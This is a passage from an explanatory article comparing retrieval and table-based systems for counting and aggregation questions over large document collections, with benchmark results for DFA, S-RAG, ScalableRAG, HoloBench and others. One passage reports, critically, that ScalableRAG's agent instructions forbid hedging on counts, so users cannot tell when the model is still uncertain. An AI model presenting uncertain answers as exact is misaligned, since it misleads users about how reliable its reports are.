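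DFA's error, in contrast, is close to the error expected from the evidence it missed. If each entity appeared in exactly one chunk and a system made no false inclusions, its count would fall short by the share of entities it missed, so its mean normalised error would be 1 minus its recall. For DFA that is 0.79, and the actual error is 0.861. Misses alone probably account for somewhat less than 0.79, because a system needs to find only one of the chunks that mention an entity.

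Guessing works because most of the gold counts are small. A program that always answers zero has an error of 1 on every question. One that always answers 2 has an error of 0.5 when the truth is 4, 0.33 when it is 3 and nothing when it is 2. The full distribution of gold counts is unpublished, but suppose that the 197 small ones are spread evenly from 1 to 5 and the other 165 evenly from 6 to 15. Programs that ignore the question would then score as follows:

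| Answer to every question | Mean normalised error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 1.57 | 4.1 |

On the original 45 papers, which kept all 362 questions, plain RAG had a mean absolute error of 3.522. Under the assumed distribution, always answering 5 would do almost as well as plain RAG. GPT-4o-mini without documents had a mean absolute error of 3.908 and a median normalised error of 0.500, the same median as plain RAG.

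*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains why the best constant depends on the error measure. For absolute error, the best constant is the median of the possible values. For percentage error, it is the median after dividing each value's probability by the value, which gives small values more weight. In the example above, the ordinary median is 5 and the reweighted median is 2.

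Gneiting also simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and the current level of volatility, while another predicted 0.05 every day. The constant forecast had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 versus 0.97, and its percentage error was about 18 times lower. Any test that reports these errors for counts should also report the errors of the best constant answer, which AggBench doesn't do.

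DFA looks better on the 45 papers alone, where it found 62.3% of the evidence and had the lowest mean absolute error (2.670) and median normalised error (0.464) of any system. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it had the lowest errors on this version, but its mean normalised error of 0.544 was higher than plain RAG's 0.463 and HippoRAG's 0.503. DFA probably did better on absolute error because better evidence helps most on large counts, which dominate that measure. The normalised error depends more on small counts, where a single false inclusion can turn a correct 1 into a 2, giving an error of 1.

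### How DFA works

The name stands for disambiguation, filtering and aggregation. Before searching, the model checks the question against a list of seven kinds of ambiguity. If it finds one, it prompts the user to clarify and rewrites the question. In an invented example, the answer to "How many experiments mention dataset X?" is 52 if each paper counts as one experiment and 136 if each section does.

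Zhu and colleagues tested this stage separately on 492 deliberately ambiguous questions. A second model played the user, and people judged the rewritten questions. GPT-4o-mini got 75.8% right when it classified the ambiguity first and 69.3% when it rewrote the question directly. Even with the classification step, about a quarter of the questions would have gone into the search with the wrong meaning.

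The filtering stage starts with the whole corpus and narrows it in rounds. In each round the model chooses a tool, such as exact or fuzzy text matching, and its settings. The software saves the set of chunks after every round and keeps the discarded ones, so the model can go back to an earlier set if a filter has removed too much. The model also receives summaries of the discarded chunks. When Zhu and colleagues gave it only the chunks it had kept, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.55.

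The remaining chunks may not fit into one context window, so DFA packs similar chunks together in batches, and the model identifies the qualifying entities in each batch. It then compares entities across batches and merges duplicates. Packing similar chunks together makes two mentions of the same dataset more likely to be in the same batch, which reduces the number of comparisons needed later. On the 45-paper version, this method needed 5 model calls and 41 comparisons between batches, while a simpler packing method needed 51 and 247. These figures don't measure how often the merges are correct.

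Zhu and colleagues ran DFA on the expanded corpus with four models, all released in 2024 or 2025. The third column gives the error that misses alone would produce, on the same assumption of one chunk per entity:

| Model | Evidence recall | Error from misses alone | Mean normalised error | Median normalised error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.1% | 0.79 | 0.861 | 0.667 | 3.174 |
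| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.0% | 0.51 | 0.732 | 0.750 | 2.870 |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.2% | 0.52 | 1.733 | 0.833 | 5.065 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.8% | 0.62 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 4.000 |

Gemini 3 Flash more than doubled GPT-4o-mini's recall, but its counts were only slightly closer to the correct ones. All four had larger errors than plain RAG with GPT-4o-mini, which was the worst at finding evidence apart from the model without documents.

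Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B found nearly the same share of the evidence, but Qwen's mean normalised error was more than twice as high. Most of that gap must have arisen after filtering, when the models judged and merged entities. Qwen's mean error was 1.733, and an undercount cannot have an error above 1, so Qwen must have returned more than double the correct count on some questions. It is impossible to tell from the averages whether it accepted entities that did not qualify or counted the same ones repeatedly.

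The published analysis of DFA's mistakes gives causes for only about 20% of its wrong answers. In about 15% of all wrong answers, the model gave a filtering tool the wrong settings. In roughly another 5%, it kept repeating the same tool call, probably because its record of earlier steps had become too long or disorganised.

### Raising the retrieval limit

An obvious remedy for missing evidence is to retrieve more chunks. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues tried this on the 45-paper version, again with GPT-4o-mini. Plain RAG's recall stayed below 10% at every limit, as mentioned earlier, but its error changed a great deal:

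| Retrieval limit | Evidence recall | Mean normalised error | Median normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2% | 0.463 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 6.6% | 0.598 | 0.429 |
| 20 | 9.3% | 1.039 | 0.444 |
| 50 | 7.2% | 1.855 | 0.500 |

The mean error quadrupled while the median hardly changed, because some counts became far too high. A plausible explanation is that a model given five passages has little to count, so it gives a small number, which tends to be near the small gold answer. With fifty passages, nearly all irrelevant, it has many more things to count by mistake.

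This would also explain why plain RAG did so much better than the model without documents on the expanded corpus, despite finding hardly any evidence. Plain RAG's main result on the 45 papers matches the row for a limit of 5, the setting with the lowest recall and the lowest mean error.

The recall figure for a limit of 50 chunks is suspect. The first 50 chunks in a ranking include the first 20, so raising the limit from 20 to 50 should not lower recall. Yet recall fell both here and on SpiderQA, a companion test of 201 questions for which Zhu and colleagues turned database tables into text. Something other than the limit seems to have changed between the runs.

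Recall and accuracy are also weakly linked in two other systems, without that anomaly. As the limit rose from 5 to 50, the recall of LightRAG, another graph-based system, rose from 3.3% to 14.7%, but its mean error fell only from 0.930 to 0.888. DeepNote's recall rose from 1.5% to 9.4%, but its error also rose, from 0.621 to 0.920. On SpiderQA, DeepNote already found 82.7% of the evidence at a limit of 5. Raising the limit to 50 increased that to 96.5%, but the error stayed at about 0.43.

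A higher limit does help with other kinds of question. In *AuthTrace* (2026), which tests questions about the collected writings of single authors, answers kept improving as the limit rose from 5 to 15, even though a growing share of the retrieved passages was irrelevant. The model can leave an irrelevant passage out of a prose answer, but if it mistakes one for a match when counting, the count goes up by one.

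Newer models and a stronger search step find more, but not everything. *QO-Bench* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 785 questions about corporate events, such as mergers and changes of chief executive, over 22,984 news articles. The search combined an embedding model with BM25, and another model reranked the results. It covered 22.5% of the relevant articles when limited to 10 chunks and 53.7% when limited to 200. For questions that involve counting or grouping, such as which firms made at least four acquisitions, coverage rose from 11.4% to 45.4%.

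Zhang and colleagues also gave the models the supporting passages directly, without a search. On the counting and grouping questions, Qwen3.6-27B then returned 56.2% of the correct items and DeepSeek v4-pro returned 59.9%. Even with a retrieval limit high enough to capture every relevant article, these models would have missed about two in five items.

### A question about the legal domain

Several systems failed on the earlier question, "How many papers apply to the legal domain?" The wording mismatch that made plain RAG miss a chunk can easily arise here when a paper tests its method on legal texts such as court judgments but never discusses law as a field. Passages about applications and domains in general would then rank higher than the paper's own passages.

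RAT (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was the method with the longer chain of reasoning. The model drafts its reasoning as a series of steps, then goes through them in order, searching for passages and revising the draft at each step. Zhu and colleagues attribute its failure to stopping at partial evidence, but the published algorithm stops after the last drafted step without checking whether evidence is still missing, so a four-step draft leads to four searches whether the corpus contains three legal papers or thirty.

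The explanation for HippoRAG's failure is less convincing. Zhu and colleagues describe it as a schema-first system, meaning it fixes its categories before reading the documents, and say that those categories did not include the legal domain. But *HippoRAG* (Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) calls its graph "schemaless", because a language model extracts whatever phrases and relations it finds in each passage.

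The trouble may lie in how HippoRAG begins a search. It picks out the named entities in the question, matches them to the most similar phrases in the graph and spreads outwards along the links. This suits a search for a Stanford professor who works on Alzheimer's, the example Gutiérrez and colleagues give. "The legal domain" is less specific, so the search may have started from a poor match and reached only the papers linked to it. HippoRAG had the lowest mean and median normalised errors of all the systems on the expanded corpus, so it was not weak in general.

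DFA got this question right. It filtered the chunks for words such as "legal" and "law", loosened and tightened the match over several rounds, and recovered all the evidence. The method suits this question because a few obvious keywords cover most of the ways a paper would describe legal applications. But "law" also matches "scaling laws", a common phrase in papers on language models, and the model has to reject those chunks at the next stage. Many other conditions have no such keywords, and across the expanded test DFA with GPT-4o-mini missed almost four-fifths of the evidence.

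## Hotels and World Cup: turning documents into tables and sets

DFA searched the chunks again for every question and missed most of the evidence. A system can instead read every document once, before anyone asks a question, and enter the facts in a table, so that a database can count, sort and average them. In November 2025, Koshorek and colleagues at AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells language models, published such a system, S-RAG, with two datasets for testing it, Hotels and World Cup.

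### Invented hotels and real tournaments

Hotels has 350 web pages about fictional hotels and 193 questions about them. Koshorek and colleagues first listed the fields a hotel should have, such as its city and its manager's name, and generated a record of values for each hotel. A language model then turned each record into a booking page of about 600 tokens, working some of the values into ordinary sentences. A model also wrote questions from samples of the records, such as one about the availability status of the hotel with the most reviews.

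World Cup uses real documents, the 22 Wikipedia pages on the men's football tournaments from 1930 to 2022, which average almost 19,000 tokens. Koshorek and colleagues deleted the main summary table from each page, compiled 22 records by hand and generated questions from them. The paper gives 83 questions in one place and 88 in another, and AI21's description of the published dataset gives 88.

A language model may be able to answer questions about real documents without reading them. To measure this, Koshorek and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, the questions without any documents. A language model judge compared its answers with the gold answers and gave it 0.71 out of 1 on World Cup and 0.05 on Hotels. A system with poor retrieval can therefore score well on World Cup by using memorized Wikipedia content, but memorized content helps little on Hotels.

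*SynthWorlds* (2025) turns this idea into a measurement. It pairs a corpus about real entities with a matching one about invented entities, and defines the knowledge advantage as

KA = P(real) − P(invented)

where P is the score on each corpus. For o3 without documents, the difference between World Cup and Hotels is 0.712 − 0.049 = 0.663. That is only a rough estimate of the help from memory, because the two datasets are not a matched pair and one may simply have harder questions.

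### How S-RAG builds and queries its table

S-RAG starts by inferring a schema, the list of fields that become the table's columns. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reads sample documents and proposes fields, each with a type, a description and a few example values. It refines the schema over three more rounds, in which it also sees sample questions. In all, it sees 12 documents and 10 questions. Its instructions discourage fields that hold lists, so a hotel's facilities would become separate yes-or-no columns for the pool, the airport shuttle and so on.

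Next, a language model reads every document and fills in one record for each, leaving a field empty if the document gives no value. The model receives the field descriptions and examples with every document so that it writes values the same way throughout. A program checks that each value has the right type, and the records become the rows of the table.

When a question arrives, a language model translates it into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The model sees the schema and a summary of each column, with the minimum, maximum and mean of a numerical field or the distinct values of a text field. The question about the most-reviewed hotel might become

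`SELECT availability_status FROM hotels ORDER BY review_count DESC LIMIT 1`

The database runs the query over all 350 rows, and GPT-4o writes an answer from the result. No retrieval limit applies, and no language model has to compare 350 numbers. But a mistake in the table stays there for every later question.

These were the model judge's scores:

| System | Hotels | World Cup |
|---|---|---|
| o3 without documents | 0.049 | 0.712 |
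| Vector RAG | 0.331 | 0.676 |
| As much of the corpus as fits in the prompt | 0.473 | 0.441 |
| OpenAI's file-search agent | 0.184 | 0.566 |
| S-RAG, inferred schema | 0.518 | 0.769 |
| S-RAG, hand-made schema | 0.899 | 0.856 |

Vector RAG and the filled prompt used o3 to write their answers. S-RAG used the weaker GPT-4o because the reasoning had already taken place in the database.

On World Cup, all three conventional systems did worse with documents than o3 did without any. Koshorek and colleagues told every model to use only the supplied text, so the models may have left out answers they had memorized when the passages were incomplete. Memorized answers can therefore distort the comparison in either direction, depending on how closely a model follows that instruction.

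Scores also depend heavily on the choice of questions. In a conference talk earlier that year, *RAG Evaluation Is Broken! Here's Why (And How to Fix It)*, Belfer and Granot (2025) reported that a common RAG pipeline correctly answered 5% of their questions about the same 22 tournaments, and OpenAI's system 11%. The comparable figures in the paper, which used a new set of questions, are 68% and 57%. Both speakers worked at AI21, and Granot is a co-author of the paper.

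On Hotels, vector RAG passed 40 chunks of up to 500 tokens each to the model. A typical page fills two chunks, so the model received text from roughly 20 to 40 of the 350 hotels. OpenAI's agent could search without limit but did worse. Koshorek and colleagues attribute this to the agent's inability to tell when it has found everything.

The filled prompt scored closest to S-RAG with an inferred schema. Hotels has about 209,000 tokens, just over the 200,000 that o3 can take in. Models with context windows of a million tokens were already available in 2025 and could have read every page, so this result is weak evidence of what a long prompt can achieve today. S-RAG's lead over o3 was also only about nine questions out of 193, which could be chance.

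Replacing the inferred schema with the hand-made one raised the Hotels score from 0.518 to 0.899. The inferred schema lacked some fields needed for the questions and described others too loosely. Koshorek and colleagues argue that the hand-made schema is practical because it took only a few hours to make. But it contained every field needed for the test questions, and a firm building a table has no list of the questions its staff will ask next year.

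Hotels also suits S-RAG unusually well. Every page began as a row of a table, so some schema must fit them all. The values are probably easy to extract, too. If a model read each value correctly 99% of the time, a column of 350 values would be error-free only 3% of the time. Many errors would not change a given answer, but a score of 0.899 still suggests nearly flawless reading, which is unlikely with real contracts.

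FinanceBench is a public test on company reports, with documents averaging about 110,000 tokens. On the 50 questions that Koshorek and colleagues treat as aggregative, S-RAG scored 0.234 with an inferred schema and 0.725 with a hand-made one, compared with 0.598 for vector RAG. These questions usually need only one document, so they test S-RAG's reading of long reports more than its ability to combine information from many documents.

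### A wrong average and a wrong unit

One World Cup question asks for the average number of goals per tournament. The three systems gave these answers:

| System | Goals found | Tournaments found | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector RAG | 1,739 | 13 | 133.8 |
| As much of the corpus as fits | 954 | 8 | 119.25 |
| S-RAG | 2,720 | 22 | 123.64 |

All three divisions are correct, but vector RAG was missing nine tournaments, including 1954, and the filled prompt had room for only eight pages. Vector RAG's average is 8% too high and the filled prompt's is about 4% too low. The judge marked both wrong.

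The 1,000-contract example showed that a partial sample gives an unbiased average if retrieval is unrelated to the values. Here the nine missing tournaments had 981 goals in total, an average of 109, so vector RAG had found the higher-scoring ones. That may be luck, but a similar bias would arise if, for example, recent tournaments had more goals and more text about them.

Both wrong replies stated how many tournaments they covered, so an alert reader could spot the gap. Errors inside a table are harder to notice. On FinanceBench, the inferred schema described the capital expenditure field only as "The capital expenditure of the company", with no unit. S-RAG then stored the value 1 for two companies, one that spent a million and one that spent a billion. In a query for the highest spending, the two would tie, and a company that spent five million, stored as 5, would rank above the one that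 spent a billion. The type check would not catch the error, since 1 is a valid number.

Empty fields can cause similar errors. SQL's average function skips them, so if the extraction step misses a hotel's rating, the hotel is left out of the average without warning. S-RAG gives the model writing the query a count of the non-empty, non-zero values in each column, but the model still has to detect that the count is too low.

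### ScalableRAG and sets built at question time

S-RAG builds its table before it receives a question, so it can use only the columns already there. In July 2026, Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues at Cohesity, which sells data backup and search software, published *Scalable RAG*. It describes ScalableRAG, a system that extracts information only after it receives the question.

ScalableRAG is an agent with a store of named sets. At the start the store contains one set, `all`, with every document in it. A program picks up to five keywords from the question, counts the documents that contain each one, and gives the model these counts. The model then works in steps, choosing one tool at a time, and each new set stays available under its name. The main tool is a filter:

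filter(pattern, S) → S⁺, S⁻

One tool divides a set S into the documents that match a pattern, S⁺, and those that don't, S⁻, and saves both. The patterns are regular expressions, which describe the form of a piece of text, such as a number followed by "stars". Other tools intersect, merge or subtract sets. An extraction tool takes a number, date or piece of text from each document in a set, and another tool calculates the count, sum, average, minimum or maximum. The loop ends when the model answers. If the model runs out of steps first, it must give its best answer.

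To find the average rating of Prague hotels that have a pool, an invented example, the model might filter `all` for "Prague", filter the result for "pool" and read a few of the pages. If some contain "no pool on site", it might tighten the pattern, then extract the ratings from the remaining pages and average them. After each step, a program removes the page text from the conversation but keeps the sets' names and sizes. As with Kim and colleagues' retrieval programs, the context window therefore doesn't limit how many documents a set can hold.

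Much of the design is meant to stop the model from filtering too narrowly. Suppose the pattern "rated 4 stars" matches 30 pages, while 38 pages contain both "rated" and "stars". The tool reports that eight pages probably use a different format and suggests that the model read the excluded pages. It also counts the excluded documents that still contain the question's main keyword. When every document in a small set matches a pattern, it checks how many documents outside the set also match. The counting tool warns the model before counting a set that the model never refined, and the extraction tool reports how many documents yielded a value.

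The tool also gives a warning when a filter finds nothing. In one published run, the question was where the performer of a certain song was detained. The model had narrowed the corpus to two documents, but its searches for "detain" and "arrest" found nothing. After each search, the tool suggested a simpler pattern. A third search, for "prison" or "jail", found the relevant sentence.

A filter that returns nothing is easy to notice, but one that finds 32 of 40 relevant hotels appears to have worked. The automatic counts use words from the question or the pattern, so they miss a page that advertises "two heated lagoons" without mentioning a pool. The model is instructed to read two or three excluded documents before it counts, so it could still find such a page. But if eight of 300 excluded pages belonged in the set, a random sample of three would include at least one of the eight only about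 8% of the time.

### Exact execution and the right filter

Hasson and colleagues advertise "exact corpus operations", meaning that each set contains every document that matches its pattern and each calculation covers the whole set. They call this execution exactness. The system calculates |S(p)| without error, where S(p) is the set of documents that match pattern p. The correct count is |S(q)|, where S(q) is the set of documents that satisfy the question, so the model has to choose a pattern that makes the two sets the same. Hasson and colleagues say their warnings cannot guarantee this.

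The agent's instructions hide that distinction from the user. They require the model to answer counting questions with a single whole number and never to say "at least" or "approximately", because "hedging is always wrong". If the model is uncertain about its filter, it is supposed to refine the set and count again. A user who receives the answer 32 cannot tell whether the model was still uncertain when it ran out of steps.

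Hasson and colleagues tested ScalableRAG on both parts of Hotels, using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, for every system. The version with a light index looks up words and common patterns in advance. A-RAG is an agent that can search by keyword or by meaning and read documents, but stores no sets. These are the judge's scores out of 100, with 95% confidence intervals:

| System | 50 pages, 138 questions | 350 pages, 193 questions |
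|---|---|---|
| ScalableRAG, no index | 71.74 (64.20–79.28) | 55.96 (48.89–63.03) |
| ScalableRAG, light index | 73.15 (65.67–80.63) | 62.44 (55.60–69.28) |
| S-RAG, inferred schema | 35.51 (27.43–43.59) | 46.63 (39.53–53.73) |
| A-RAG | 31.52 (23.70–39.34) | 22.02 (16.14–27.90) |
| Standard RAG, 100 chunks | 30.80 (23.03–38.57) | 13.99 (9.05–18.93) |

Hasson and colleagues emphasise the 36-point lead over S-RAG on the 50 pages. Those pages are the dataset's training split, and AI21 intended the 350 for evaluation. Using the training split was not cheating, since Hasson and colleagues fitted nothing to the gold answers. But on the 350 pages, the lead shrinks to 9.3 points without an index, and the two intervals overlap. With the light index, the lead is 15.8 points, which is hard to attribute to chance.

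S-RAG was the only system in the table to do better on 350 pages than on 50. A likely reason is luck in choosing the schema. If S-RAG fails to create a column for, say, the number of reviews, it gets almost every question about reviews wrong. The confidence intervals account for the choice of questions but not for this kind of luck, so they probably understate the uncertainty in S-RAG's score. Generating the schema several times from the same pages would show how much the score varies.

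Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. AI21 sells language models to businesses, and Belfer and Granot mentioned clients whose documents suit S-RAG. Cohesity sells search over its customers' stored data. Cohesity measured a score of 46.63 for S-RAG on the 350 pages, reasonably close to the 51.8 that AI21 reported, so there is little sign that it handicapped S-RAG. Hasson and colleagues left out the version of S-RAG with a hand-made schema, which had scored 89.9 with AI21's judge, because none of the other systems received human help with the corpus. That is fair when comparing automatic systems, but a firm that knows its questions in advance should still consider designing the table by hand.

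The results also depend on the scoring rule. On the 50 pages, ScalableRAG without an index has a judge score of 71.74 but an exact match score of 23.19. Exact match gives 1 if the answer equals the gold answer after light normalisation, and 0 otherwise. Out of 138 questions, the judge score is equivalent to 99 correct answers, and the exact match score to 32.

Differences in wording probably explain most of this gap. The gold answer to the question about average goals is a full sentence, so the bare reply "123.64" would fail exact match, and the same probably happens on Hotels. Some of the gap may also come from partial credit, because the judge deducted only 1/L for each missing or extra item in a list of L items, though it required counts to be exactly right. On the 350 pages, S-RAG scores 14.51 on exact match, and ScalableRAG scores 13.99 without an index and 14.51 with one, so ranking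 them requires trusting the judge. A second judge, Gemini 2.5, gave nearly the same scores as the first.

Hasson and colleagues tested what the stored sets contribute by removing them and keeping the pattern-matching tools. The score on the 50 pages fell from 71.74 to 38.4, or from 99 correct answers to 53. They conclude that storing and combining sets accounts for the gain. But the experiment probably removed more than storage, because the calculation tools work on stored values and many of the warnings compare one set with another. Removing the calculation programs from GlobalRAG also eliminated most of its score. Testing an agent that kept the sets but did its own arithmetic would show how much each part matters.

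The evidence that ScalableRAG counts well is weak outside Hotels. Hasson and colleagues built a second test from 75 transcripts of US congressional hearings, but 69 of its 100 questions concern a single hearing. ScalableRAG scored 82.0 without an index and A-RAG scored 78.5, a difference well within the margin of error. The gold answers came from regular expressions, which ScalableRAG also uses to search.

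With the light index, ScalableRAG scored 81.5 on multi-hop questions from 2WikiMultihopQA over a corpus of five million documents, taking about 14 seconds per question. But the largest corpus on which it answered mostly aggregation questions contained only the 350 hotel pages.

### SQL, graphs and passages on company filings

S-RAG's score combines how well a model fills in a table with how well it queries one. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Amin, September 2026) examines querying on its own. It covers 167,050 filings by 10,511 companies to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Programs filled most of its tables from forms and lists that already had a fixed layout, so no language model had to extract those values.

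Amin compared three ways of answering. Text-to-SQL had a model write a database query. Vector RAG retrieved eight chunks. In the third, a model searched a graph of companies, people, subsidiaries and auditors, and a fixed program then collected the details of each company it had found. All three used DeepSeek V4 Flash, with its reasoning mode off. There were 20 questions, five in each of four categories, and each system answered every question three times:

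| Category | Text-to-SQL | Vector RAG | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's disclosures | 7/15 | 3/15 | 15/15 |
| Aggregation | 15/15 | 0/15 | 6/15 |
| A person's companies, with subsidiaries and risks | 0/15 | 0/15 | 14/15 |
| Whether a subsidiary also files in its own right | 14/15 | 6/15 | 15/15 |

To pass, an answer had to name every required entity, name no forbidden one and contain a relevant keyword. If the question had a list of correct filings, the answer also had to cite at least one of them. The paper's abstract mentions a model judge, but the body describes fixed rules and argues against using a judge.

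Text-to-SQL answered every aggregation question correctly each time, which fits the idea that computation is the easy stage once the facts are in columns. When asked where the largest number of subsidiaries were incorporated, and how many there were, the graph correctly answered Delaware but gave the number as 2,415 instead of 62,504. The model had written a query that grouped subsidiaries by company, so 2,415 was the figure for a single company. The answer also cited 190 filings, which made it look thoroughly documented.

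Vector RAG's score of zero on the aggregation questions means very little, because its index contained only the sections in which companies describe their risks, and the questions ask about auditors, subsidiaries, form types and company insiders. It could not have found the answers no matter how many passages it retrieved. According to Amin, it reported that it couldn't find them instead of guessing.

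Its score of 3 out of 15 on single-company questions is more informative. When asked about the supply-chain risks Moderna had disclosed, it retrieved passages on supply chains from Entegris, NVIDIA and three other companies. It had passed the same question when the corpus held only one month of filings. Adding eleven more months brought in many more passages on the subject, and the ranking had no reliable way to restrict results to the right company.

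Six of the 180 answers contained what Amin calls confident falsehoods, and all six came from text-to-SQL on the questions about people. Asked about Monica Lozano, the model searched for the surname and included companies linked to Mariano and Santiago Lozano. The query ran without an error, but its condition was too broad, which produced these false inclusions. The table had a unique number for each person, so a better query could have distinguished them. Amin deliberately picked people with shared surnames, so six in 180 doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

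This problem got worse when Amin improved the description of the database by adding a sentence explaining how it stores company names. Text-to-SQL then began to answer questions about people that it had previously declined, and it made more false statements.

The differences between categories are large, but Amin designed both the graph and the questions, and each category has only five questions. The paper also reports some figures inconsistently. It gives the number of cases in which the graph system needed a second attempt at its query as 19 of 60 in one place and 34 in another. A gap of one answer, such as 15 to 14 in the last category, is too small to interpret.

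### Documents that do not fit one table

S-RAG assumes that every document describes the same kind of thing. Hasson and colleagues also ran it on collections of Wikipedia articles about subjects such as people, films and places, which have few fields in common. It scored 14.75 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 3.33 on MuSiQue, while standard RAG scored 43.80 and 38.49. Both benchmarks consist of multi-hop questions, but counting over such a mixed collection would also require shared fields that the documents lack.

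Belfer and Granot proposed sorting the documents into groups first and giving each group its own schema. *Structure-then-Query* (Lin, 2026) develops a similar idea in a system called AnnoIndex. People define a few broad fields, such as a document's source and subject area. A language model then proposes entity types that divide the documents into tables, and after that it proposes the fields for each table. Lin reports an average F1 of 0.87 on three datasets, the highest of the systems compared.

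AnnoIndex also tries to handle questions that need a field nobody foresaw. It uses the existing columns to narrow down the documents and extracts the new field only from those that remain. It tries regular expressions first, then a small language model and finally a large one, and saves the values for later questions. Like vector search, this narrowing can permanently lose evidence, because a wrong value in an existing column may remove a relevant document before extraction begins.

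S-RAG has a simpler fallback for a missing column. It uses SQL to select a group of documents and then applies ordinary RAG to them. On all 150 FinanceBench questions, this version scored 0.702 with a hand-made schema, compared with 0.677 for vector RAG, a difference of about four questions. For counting questions, though, the retrieval limit applies again whenever the selected group is large.

A question can still be ambiguous when the table has the column it needs. Belfer and Granot give two examples from the World Cup. Germany has won the tournament once under that name and three times as West Germany, so the number of German wins is one or four depending on how the table records the winner and how the query treats it. Japan and South Korea co-hosted the 2002 tournament. If the host column contains "South Korea and Japan", a query for tournaments where the host equals "Japan" returns none.

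Documents that describe several entities cause a different problem. S-RAG stores one row per document, and ScalableRAG's sets are sets of documents. If one file in an archive lists 12 contracts, both systems would naturally count one contract instead of 12. ScalableRAG can extract a list from each document, but Hasson and colleagues concede that graphs or multiple tables may work better when documents contain many entities.

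Amin's database has a separate table with one row for each subsidiary. The longest list has 2,780 subsidiaries, while 275 companies list only one. Language models tend to cap the number of rows a query returns, and one company's subsidiaries can take up all of them. The model may then report that the other companies have none, which is much the same failure as a retrieval limit that is too low. Amin's software raised the cap to 2,000 rows and then passed on at most six per company. Counting in the database avoids the problem because a total takes up one row however many subsidiaries there are. But US rules let companies leave minor subsidiaries off their lists, so even a correct query gives only a minimum for each company.

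## HoloBench and CorpusQA: database questions asked of plain text

Koshorek and colleagues knew the correct answer to every Hotels question because each hotel page had started as a row in a table. The same idea can produce a test of almost any size. Researchers take a table, compute an answer with a database query, and give the model its facts as text along with the question in ordinary language. S-RAG used SQL to answer questions, but these tests use it only to produce the gold answers, and the model never sees the table. HoloBench, from 2024, writes its text from existing tables. CorpusQA, from January 2026, instead extracts a table from real documents and gives the model the documents.

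The idea comes from research on neural databases, which store facts as plain sentences without a schema. *Neural Databases* (Thorne, Yazdani and colleagues, 2020) proposed such a system, and *Database Reasoning Over Text* (Thorne, Silvestri and colleagues, 2021) tested the approach on collections of 25 to 1,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. With 25 facts, the language model T5 scored 66% when it received all of them and 86% when it received only the relevant ones. The score rose to 90% when a model read the relevant facts in small groups and an ordinary program did the counting and comparing. GlobalRAG and S-RAG later adopted this division of labour.

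### HoloBench: more text or more relevant text

*Holistic Reasoning with Long-Context LMs* (Maekawa, Iso and Bhutani, 2024) introduces HoloBench, which is built from five public databases about wine, a music shop, a college, flights and football. It has 90 questions, each with a matching SQL query. A program samples rows until the text reaches a chosen length and turns each row into a sentence, using one of five templates for that table. For example, an airport's row becomes a sentence giving the airport's name, city, country and elevation. The query runs only on the sampled rows, so the gold answer depends on the sample. This makes memorized facts less useful, because the airport with the most routes in reality may not have the most in the sample.

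A row counts as relevant if it comes from a table that the query uses, even if it fails the question's conditions. For a question about wines from Sonoma County, every sampled wine is relevant. Maekawa and colleagues increased the total length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens in two ways. One series kept the relevant text at 2,000 tokens, and the other kept it at half of the total. These are some of the scores out of 100, for models from 2024 and early 2025:

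| Model | 4,000 tokens, 2,000 relevant | 64,000 tokens, 2,000 relevant | 64,000 tokens, 32,000 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0 | 44.8 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 52.0 | 37.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.3 | 41.9 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.6 | 42.2 | 31.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.2 | 53.0 | 48.2 |
| o3-mini | 68.6 | 42.7 | 22.4 |

Maekawa and colleagues conclude that the amount of relevant information matters more than the length of the text. For Llama, they compare a drop from 64.0 to 30.2 with a drop from 64.0 to 44.8. But the first drop combines both effects, because the text also became 16 times longer.

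The table allows a fairer comparison. Making the text 16 times longer, with the relevant part unchanged, lowered Llama's score by 19.2 points. Then making the relevant part 16 times larger, with the length unchanged, lowered it by another 14.6. Across all 14 models tested, the average drop was 16 points for the first step and 12 for the second. Length caused the larger drop for ten of the models, though not for GPT-4o, the paper's other example. These results don't support ranking the amount of relevant information above length.

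### Why a maximum is easier than a count

HoloBench puts counts, sums and averages in one category and maxima and minima in another. Maxima and minima were the easiest type at every text length, while scores on counts, sums and averages fell as the text grew. Maekawa and colleagues give these results only as charts, and because they pool counts with averages, the results don't show which of the two is harder.

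A simple model of the errors explains most of the pattern. Suppose a language model overlooks each of n qualifying records with probability p, independently, and makes no other mistakes. Then

P(count is right) = (1 − p)ⁿ

P(maximum is right) = 1 − p

If p is 1%, the count is right 37% of the time with 100 records and 0.004% of the time with 1,000. The maximum is right 99% of the time in both cases, because only one record has to be processed correctly. An average, as in the 1,000-contract example, is usually close but seldom exact.

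Maekawa and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers to one question over inputs of different lengths: which airport receives flights from the largest number of different airports, and how many? With 4,000 tokens, GPT-4o listed the routes and correctly answered Kazan, with 7. With 8,000, it again chose Kazan but counted 6 instead of 7. With 64,000, it described a method without carrying it out and answered Kazan with 10, when the correct answer was Chengdu with 40. The question combines the difficulty of counting with that of finding a maximum, because the values being compared are counts. Writing out the steps seems to matter most for counting. When Maekawa and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer without reasoning, it rarely solved questions in the counting and averaging category, while its accuracy fell less on maxima and minima.

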